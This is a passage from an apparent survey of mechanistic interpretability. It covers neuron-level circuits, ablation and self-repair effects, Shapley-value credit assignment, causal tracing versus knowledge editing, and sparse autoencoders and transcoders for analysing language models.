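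To run a circuit $C$ with nodes $V$, they replaced every other node with its average activation $\bar v$ over the dataset:

$$C(x) = M(x;\ \text{do}(v = \bar v)\ \text{for every } v \notin V).$$

The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}.$$

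Here $M$ is the intact model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated, and $\bar C$ is the model with only the circuit ablated. Suppose the average score is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every node ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit lowers the score to 1.4, its completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

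Researchers need to measure both faithfulness and completeness because a model may have redundant mechanisms. If it had two copies of the mechanism for agreement, a circuit containing one copy could have a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit would change nothing, so its completeness would also be 1.

The test covers only part of how a model handles subject-verb agreement. Averaging over sentences from one template preserves everything they share, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. In the most relevant comparison, only MLP neurons were candidate nodes, and the attention heads kept running. A circuit can therefore score well without explaining how information about grammatical number travels from the subject to the verb.

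### Two hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues first ranked nodes with Integrated Gradients. Circuits built from neurons, taken before the down-projection, were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs. Learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons, but that gap closed when the group switched to RelP, a rule Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at the same time.

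RelP runs the model normally but simplifies it when computing gradients. It holds the scale in each layer normalisation, the sigmoid factor in each SiLU, and the attention weights constant at their values on the current input. A node's score is the same product as in ordinary gradient attribution, but with the gradient taken from this simplified model.

The product inside each neuron needs one more correction. Suppose the gate value is 2, the second value is 3 and the frozen sigmoid factor is 0.88, so the neuron's activation is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its slope assigns 5.3 to the gate and another 5.3 to the second value, which adds up to twice the activation. RelP halves the slope wherever two such values multiply. Without this "half rule", the attribution would double every time a path passed through an MLP block.

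RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needed ten in these experiments. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it gives no credit to components that determined where a head attended. It can also give the wrong effect for a single neuron. In the invented model of theft and medicine, treating the ReLU in the same way would overestimate the effect of $n_1$, just as an ordinary gradient does. RelP is still useful because its rankings produce better circuits when researchers test them on the original, unsimplified model.

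Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token position, but with RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also gave compact circuits when the group ranked them without the contrasting sentences, and when it set ablated neurons to zero instead of the average. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to learned features but did not clearly match them.

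The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, removed connections, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. They had to keep around 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, so finding a short list of neurons does not yet give a simple mechanism.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for finding circuits whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Its score is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged across circuits of all sizes, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits score about 0.74. RelP, used to rank the connections between components, scored 0.01 on choosing the right name to complete a sentence and 0.00 on arithmetic. Two methods that rank the components themselves scored between 0.18 and 0.29 on these tasks. Heads and blocks seem to work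 well as units, provided that researchers also identify which connections matter.

### Capitals and sums

Agreement needs only one distinction, so it can't show whether neurons also reveal intermediate steps of reasoning. To test this, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already studied this task using attribution graphs built from learned features.

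For the Dallas question, the tracing returned 257 neurons. The group picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each cluster by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state, as one would expect if they carried the intermediate step.

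Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") for a majority of the full set of questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a specific role. The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker, because the researchers selected 23 neurons out of 257 for having readable descriptions and chose the steering factor separately for each cluster.

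Addition gives an even clearer example. The group traced the model on 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and, for each possible final digit, found at least one neuron whose attribution depended on it. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had a higher attribution on such a sum than on any other kind 99.9% of the time. The group found almost no comparable neurons for remainders after division by numbers other than 10, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the best neuron for sums ending in 1 had an average attribution of only 2.4% on those sums, and no neuron on the list for final digits averaged more than 4%. The automatically generated description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 mentioned the word "and" before lists, but not arithmetic.

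### Neurons shared by related tasks

Neurons might also be good units at a coarser scale, if related tasks use the same ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks grouped by the brain network that people are thought to use for them. For each task, they built pairs of problems with different answers, used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each MLP neuron, and kept the top 0.1%, which is about 2,300 neurons in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

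The overlap between two tasks' lists of top neurons, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with their activations from the contrasting problem lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain, but by only 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

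| Domain | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, which might have produced the pattern on its own. GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, represents the meanings of many of the same words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This result and controls for prompt similarity both suggest that shared vocabulary alone does not explain the full pattern.

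These results show that groups of neurons specialise, but they are weaker evidence that individual neurons do. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share somewhat under a quarter of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share few, but still far more than random lists, which would overlap by about 0.05%. Hinton and colleagues expected this mixed arrangement of distributed codes inside specialised modules.

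### Why a necessary neuron need not represent anything in particular

Some ablations do far more damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They added strong noise to the input and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then set the top units to zero, one after another, until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at least tenfold. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

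Zeroing three units raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and from 10 to more than $10^{21}$ in Gemma-7B. Other models were less fragile. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it took 45 units to raise perplexity to only about 100. After the ablation, three models of around 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks and answered simple questions with strings of backslashes or garbled characters.

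This does not show that any of these units represents a particular feature, though it may look like the best possible evidence that single neurons matter. In tests on one of the models, the search found the same three units for news reports and biographies, and in five languages. Every ability also failed together. A unit that represented theft should matter more for sentences about theft than for sums, but these units mattered equally for everything. Ablating them would destroy a model's moral verdicts only because it would destroy all its answers.

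Another of the group's experiments makes it still less likely that the units have a specific meaning. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, setting seven units to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to about 3.9 million, while halving their activations raised it only to 6.1 and reversing their sign raised it to 26. If the units encoded a feature by their sign, reversing it should do great harm. The result fits better with the units supplying a large signal that the rest of the network depends on, whatever the text is about. Qin and colleagues leave open whether there is a link with attention sinks, tokens that many heads attend to heavily regardless of their content.

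The units do not work alone either. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing all four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to about 1.6 million, but removing any three left it below 25. Scoring them one at a time would have missed the collapse. Most of the critical units are outputs of the down-projection, not neurons in the sense that Arora and colleagues defend. But those neurons include generic units too, and Arora and colleagues excluded 12 by hand because they were active in every dataset.

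The opposite mismatch also occurs. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for the network's performance. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on single units than networks that had learned to generalise. Researchers who claim that a neuron carries a feature therefore need to show both that its activity follows the feature and that changing it alters the matching behaviour much more than other behaviours. The layer 23 neuron for capitals comes close to meeting this standard, since steering it produced the name of a state rather than nonsense.

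### Two hundred neurons are still a distributed code

In their main reply to Arora and colleagues, defenders of single units accept the numbers. If agreement takes about 200 neurons, the model has no single "plural neuron" that handles it by itself. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the word before the verb had less than a tenth of the total attribution of the neurons Arora and colleagues listed at that position, and dozens of others had smaller scores.

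Many of these neurons also respond to more than one thing. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages, which fits its role well. Another, in layer 19, was negative on plural English subjects and positive on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Together, such neurons fit Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed code.

Defenders of neurons can reasonably reply that the 200 neurons need not all encode the same feature. At the subject they mostly encode the noun's number, and at the last word they mostly encode the form of the coming verb, so each feature may involve far fewer than 200. In the capitals circuit, the "Texas" cluster contained only two neurons. The circuits of learned features were about as large, which suggests that some of the size comes from the task and not from the choice of units. Two hundred is also far fewer than we would expect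 if every feature were spread evenly over a layer. The experiment therefore supports using neurons to describe circuits, but it does not support explanations that name only one neuron.

### Whether the results extend to abstract features

Agreement and geography are favourable cases because researchers can write pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being studied and know the right answer to each. Grammatical number usually has two values in English, often marked by a single word ending, and each state has one capital. This is harder with moral judgements, because whether an act is wrong depends on intentions, consequences and circumstances together, and changing one word often changes several of these at once.

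Some evidence suggests that less tidy tasks are harder to trace. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, RelP's error rose from 0.01 or less on names and arithmetic to 0.15 on two sets of science questions. Those tests used heads and blocks as nodes, so they do not show that individual neurons would do equally badly.

The closest evidence on moral judgement comes from Han and colleagues' social tasks, two of which asked about moral judgements and socially appropriate behaviour. Social reasoning had the smallest loss within its own domain, 7.9 points. The relevant features may be spread over more neurons than the top 0.1%, or other neurons may make up for the missing ones. Emotions, beliefs, social roles and norms may also have less in common than different ways of writing a sum. The average covers all nine tasks, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. A more direct test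 would trace a circuit for one kind of moral judgement and measure its faithfulness and completeness, as Arora's group did for agreement.

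## What removing one component does and does not measure

Both views rest largely on ablations of one component at a time. Those who think features are widely spread cite neurons whose removal changes almost nothing, while those who defend single units cite neurons whose removal changes a great deal. These results are hard to interpret because the effects of removing components separately often do not add up to the effect of removing the same components together.

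### Two heads and one task

Suppose a model scores 1 on a task, and two attention heads, A and B, account for the whole score. If either head can do the task alone, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1. If the task requires both heads, removing either one or both lowers the score by 1. The drops from removing each head separately therefore add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although removing both heads together lowers the score by 1 in each case.

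The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, always gives shares that add up to the total. To calculate it, one removes the heads in every possible order and averages what each head's removal costs when its turn comes. A substitute costs 0 if it goes first and 1 if it goes second, so its value is ½. A partner costs 1 if it goes first and 0 if it goes second, so its value is also ½. If $L$ is the loss from a removal, the value of A is

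$$\phi_A = L(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B) \right].$$

The bracket is the interaction between the heads, the part of the joint loss that the single losses do not predict.

| | Either head is enough | The task requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without A | 0 | 1 |
| Loss without B | 0 | 1 |
| Loss without both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

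Shapley values correct the total but do not distinguish a spare copy from an essential link. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which assigns credit to the inputs of robot-control models, therefore reports a separate interaction score. It adds inputs instead of removing them, so the signs are reversed and a negative score suggests redundancy.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because every subset must be tested. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) computes them for the three projections inside one attention head, which have only eight subsets, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$. A common shortcut keeps each head's own term and half of each pairwise interaction, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does with scores based on the entropy of attention patterns. This is exact for two heads but can fail for three. If any one of three heads is enough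 to perform the task, removing one or two has no effect, so the shortcut gives each head 0 when its Shapley value is ⅓.

In trained networks, ablating several components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual ablations. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that, in ten transformers trained to sort, ablating a group of components individually reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. In one of the networks, the individual ablations slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

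*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the reverse in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the effect expected from ablating each alone, and ablating three had 59%. The paper attributes this to redundancy. But if the features were interchangeable copies, ablating one would have little effect and ablating them all would have much more. A combined effect smaller than expected fits better with features that lie along one route or have overlapping effects.

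Even exact measurements of the effect of removing each component may not identify a working circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) removed each of the 604 connections in a model of the fly visual system individually and measured the effect, then kept only the highest-ranked connections and set the rest to zero. Reproducing the intact model's responses on most of the test clips took a median of 320 connections.

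Much smaller sets, with a median of 4.5 connections, seemed sufficient when the replacement value was the average activity on the same clip. But only three of these 16 sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output, so the averages must have leaked information about the clip. The averages in Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits came from a whole dataset, so they contained much less information about any one sentence.

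### What happens after a removal

An ablation can also change what the remaining components do. Wang and colleagues (2023) found this in GPT-2 small while studying indirect-object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead.

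Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over from ablated name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Anyone who scored the name movers by ablation alone would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

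McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a seven-billion-parameter model and saw later layers compensate in a similar way, which they named the Hydra effect. Part of the effect came from late MLP layers that normally reduce the logit of the leading answer but did so less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from these special cases to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. On a million tokens of text, they replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text. They did the same in other models and found self-repair for many heads in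 later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the lost contribution. They concluded that it probably had no single explanation.

The final layer normalisation produces some of this repair without any response from later heads or neurons. It divides the residual vector by a scale that depends on the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, which reduces the scale and increases the effect of everything left in the vector. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and the smaller scale increases the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The logit becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally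 erase what earlier components have written.

### Repair as a standing counterweight

If one neuron adds 1 to the verdict score and a later neuron always subtracts 0.4 times the first neuron's output, the score is 0.6. Removing the first neuron takes away its contribution of 1, but the subtraction stops too, so the score falls by only 0.6. The self-repair is 0.4 by Rushing and Nanda's definition, even though nothing in the network has taken on a new role.

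Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what self-repair generally is. They asked four open models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement $x$ with a partner $x'$ that differed only in the asserted fact and had the opposite answer. If a neuron has activations $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ on a pair, setting it to the value $v$ corresponds to a dose

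$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x).$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the partner statement. Suppose its activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$, and zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron well past its value for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, the same ablation is a dose of −20. Some of the noise in ablation studies may therefore arise because researchers unknowingly give each sentence a different dose.

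Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity. They then replaced each one's value with its value from the partner statement. A single neuron in Llama 3 8B, and two neurons in each of the other models, supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. Setting these core neurons to their partner values removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the models' total verdict margin.

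This is much better evidence for single units than the 200-neuron circuits for agreement are. But the swap reverses the core's signal rather than removing it, so a neutral value would probably have reduced the margin less, and nearly half of the margin remained even after the swap.

Next, they held the core at various doses and measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

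$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

$\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope of its contribution with respect to the core's signal. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$, it contributes −0.5 in the intact model, +1 when the core is neutral and +2.5 when the core is reversed. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might think that a backup had switched on.

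The intermediate doses distinguish a switch from a counterweight, because a switch would stay flat until the core's signal fell below some level, whereas a counterweight responds to every change. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict those at +½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of a direction's range. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, and 16 moved in the same direction as the core. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable name-task heads also followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

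The weights also partly predicted how steep a slope was. Steepness had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how closely the core's output matched what the direction reads. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation, although the weights predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, offer partly independent evidence. On the same name task, they split the effect of ablating name-copying heads into four terms:

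$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the drop in the margin, and $D$ is the direct contribution lost. $R$ is the release of heads that normally suppress the predicted name, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release and 0.51 from the other components. The release is a standing counterweight, because the heads were already suppressing the name in the intact model. The response of the other components could be either kind, because the study did not fit it against a dose.

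They also found that repair was weaker in larger models. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model recovered all of it, but a 12-billion-parameter one still lost about 0.38 logits. Single ablations may therefore understate a head's contribution less in large models. The larger model still compensated to some extent, since preventing selected backup heads from responding to a somewhat larger ablation added another 0.30 logits of loss. These results all come from one simple task.

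The counterweight account rests on narrow evidence. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false answers at a single token, with the name task as an additional check. They chose directions for their connection to words about truth, so 68 out of 81 does not estimate how common counterweights are. The law holds only between the two natural values of the core. The response levels off beyond full reversal, and zero ablation can fall in that range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure of roughly 30%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because a swap need not shorten the residual vector as a deletion does.

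If the account is right, ablating a core neuron measures how much the output depends on it, including the effect of the counterweights, but not how much of the verdict signal the neuron supplies. To measure how much it supplies, researchers need to hold the counterweights fixed or look at the neuron's direct contribution.

### Searching for backups

Gong and colleagues used the non-additive effects to find the missing components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of components that a researcher already considers important. For every other head $u$, it goes through these steps:

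1. Ablate $u$ in the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate $S$, then ablate $u$ as well, and record the further change.
3. Subtract the first change from the second and rank the heads by the difference.

In symbols, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

where $\delta z$ is the change in the logits and $\mathcal{E}$ is its average squared size, weighted by how likely the intact model considers each token. In the example with two heads, let $S$ contain only A. If the heads are substitutes, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 and its score is +1. If they are partners, its effect shrinks from 1 to 0 and its score is −1. An irrelevant head scores 0. The method therefore separates cases that Shapley values treat alike, and it needs only two model runs per candidate, plus two shared ones. Gong and colleagues prove that the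 change in $\delta z$ equals the sum of all the interactions between $u$ and the members of $S$.

In a test on GPT-2 small, the method ranked the remaining 141 attention heads after the three name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, where 50% is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the result depended on removing the name movers.

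After the name movers were removed, holding the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs caused a further drop of 0.90 logits. Gong's group then compared how the full model and a proposed circuit responded to the loss of the name movers. Adding the eight heads to the circuit reduced the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. A simpler ranking, which used only each head's effect after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing the heads it picked was much less like removing the known backups.

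Results beyond this well-studied circuit were weaker. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of attention head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen by the method completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the next most relevant heads of the same type in only five of the eight. The method also requires a good starting set, and single ablations may not reveal any of its members if an important computation has many substitutes.

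### Many copies or a distributed code

Removing any single unit from a layer may have almost no effect because the layer contains many copies of the same computation, or because it uses a distributed code. A researcher can understand a set of copies by studying any one of them, but cannot understand a distributed code by studying a single unit.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, uses a rank test to distinguish copied units from a distributed code. He removes a whole block of units from one layer, adds back an approximation of the block's output that varies along only $r$ directions, and raises $r$ until the model's loss recovers. In the four-unit example, if all four units are copies, they rise and fall together, so their joint output varies along a single direction and rank 1 restores it fully. In the distributed code, the six patterns for cat, horse,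 piano and the rest vary in four independent ways, so a full reconstruction needs rank 4 if each unit writes in its own direction.

High rank does not prove that a code is distributed, because a local code with one unit per item would also need rank 4. Oskin therefore also checked whether each computation had a single unit whose activity tracked it almost perfectly, as it would in a local code but not in a distributed one.

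He applied the test to a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters and specially designed MLP units. Some of these, called intersection units, multiply two values between 0 and 1, so they are active only when both values are high. Zeroing a single intersection unit typically left the loss unchanged, but zeroing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

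| | First layer | Layers 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed to restore most of the effect | 4 (restores 95%) | about 256 |
| Units per computation | about 180 | 15 to 40 |
| Best correlation with a single unit | above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The first layer therefore contained many copies of a few computations, and the deep layers used a distributed code. Oskin's measure of redundancy fell from 183 copies to 14 over the depth of the model.

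High activity was also a poor guide to importance. In every layer, one direction accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the block's activity, but in layer 10 restoring it alone recovered only 3.7% of the loss. Looking only at the most active direction in such a layer would miss nearly everything that matters for prediction.

The results also depended on the kind of feature. In layer 10, one unit detected line breaks perfectly, and single units detected digits and punctuation about as well as the best combination of units from the whole block. A feature related to clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, and no single one reproduced it. Both sides of the dispute could be right about different features in the same layer.

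Oskin suggests that ordinary transformers share this structure, but he ran the rank test only on his own design, and he trained only one copy of that model. Its training encouraged units to be either fully on or fully off, which may have affected how it divided up its computations.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained a probe to read a property from an ordinary model's activations, erased the direction the probe used, and trained another on what was left. It repeated this until the probe fell to chance or 256 directions had been erased. For parity (whether a count is odd or even), it erased about 140 directions on average from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and some runs reached the limit. If a property survives the loss of one direction, that is therefore weak evidence about whether the model needs the property. Erasing hundreds of directions is also hard to interpret, because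 on a bracket-matching task, erasing 256 random directions did almost half as much damage as erasing the ones the probes had found.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a component stores a piece of knowledge, changing that component should be the best way to change it. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this reasoning to design ROME, a method that edits one MLP weight matrix so that a model gives a different answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They chose the layer by causal tracing. This form of activation patching adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at one place, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

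*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to a layer work best for the facts that tracing located there. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. At layer 6, which the ROME editing method usually changes, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

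ROME's high success rate may explain part of this. It averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even when the task closely matched the tracing procedure.

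Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. Tracing shows where the model carries the information on a given input, which need not be where an edit can change the answer.

Later results are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact, the Eiffel Tower's location, to layer 16, 12 or 20 of a model, depending on the wording of the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the two sets of results were closely correlated in one model ($\rho = 0.98$) but much less so in the other ($\rho = 0.33$). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked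 better at the layers and word positions with the largest tracing effects. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, though some now check the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, also compared edits in eight bands of layers.

These findings may conflict less than they seem. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing predicts the best place to edit each individual fact, whereas the more favourable studies compared averages across layers or positions. Tracing could identify a region that is generally suitable for editing without locating any particular fact in it.

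If altering a neuron changes a model's answer, that alone is weak evidence that the model normally uses the neuron to reach that answer.

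## Circuits built from learned features

Altering a component can show that it affects the answer, but not how its effect reaches the answer. Many researchers therefore try to trace the chain of units that carries information from input to output for a given behaviour. Early work traced chains of attention heads. Most recent work traces chains of learned features, because a chain of polysemantic units is hard to interpret even when every link has been identified correctly.

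### From a list of heads to the connections between them

In a circuit, the units are nodes and the connections between them are edges. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can change what it receives from one earlier component and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues used this technique, called path patching, to work out how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. To test the edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$, one gives $v$ the input

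$$h_v - o_u(x) + o_u(x'),$$

where $h_v$ is its normal input and $o_u$ is what $u$ adds to the residual stream. Every other component still receives the original output of $u$, so any change in the score must have passed along this edge.

A transformer has far more edges than components, and path patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution estimates all of them with gradients:

$$\text{Edge}(u \to v) = \left( o_u(x) - o_u(x') \right)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_v},$$

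where the slope counts only changes that reach the score through $v$.

In the invented model of theft and medicine, the patching losses added up to 9 points for a gap of 5. Path patching gives 4 points for the edge from $n_1$ to $g$, 4 for the edge from $g$ to the output, 1 for the edge from $n_3$ to the output, and 0 for a direct edge from $n_1$ to the output. The edges into the output add up to the full 5 points, and they show that $n_1$ acts only through $g$, which a list of important nodes would not show.

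*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists slow run times, approximation errors and the need for a score with a nonzero gradient as weaknesses of these methods. In the invented model, $g$ is inactive on the "Buying" sentence, so the gradient there is zero and edge attribution estimates that $n_1$ has no effect, even though setting $n_1$ to its "Stealing" value would raise the score by 4. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing methods also assume a circuit is the same at every token position, although a head may do different jobs at different positions.

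An edge between two heads also doesn't show which features pass along it, because a head can carry several at once. To identify them, researchers need units that each correspond to one feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder computes the strength $f_i$ of each feature, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$:

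$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \right].$$

The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, and the sum penalises activity, so few features are active at once. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

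The pentagon of five features in two neurons shows why penalising activity helps. When feature 3 is active alone, the neurons take the values −0.81 and 0.59. An SAE that had learned the five directions could rebuild this vector exactly from feature 3 at strength 1, or from features 2 and 4 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the single feature and $3.24\lambda$ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. However, the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the feature's strength, even when it has found the right direction. For one active feature with true strength 1 and a direction of length 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$.

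Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. Larger dictionaries contained more specific features, but a larger share of their features were never active in the test sample. That share was about 2% in the smallest dictionary, which had a million features, and far higher in the largest.

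### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP shows which features are present there, but not how the MLP produced them. A transcoder learns to imitate the computation itself. It takes the MLP's input $h'$ and predicts its output:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\text{MLP}}(h') = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

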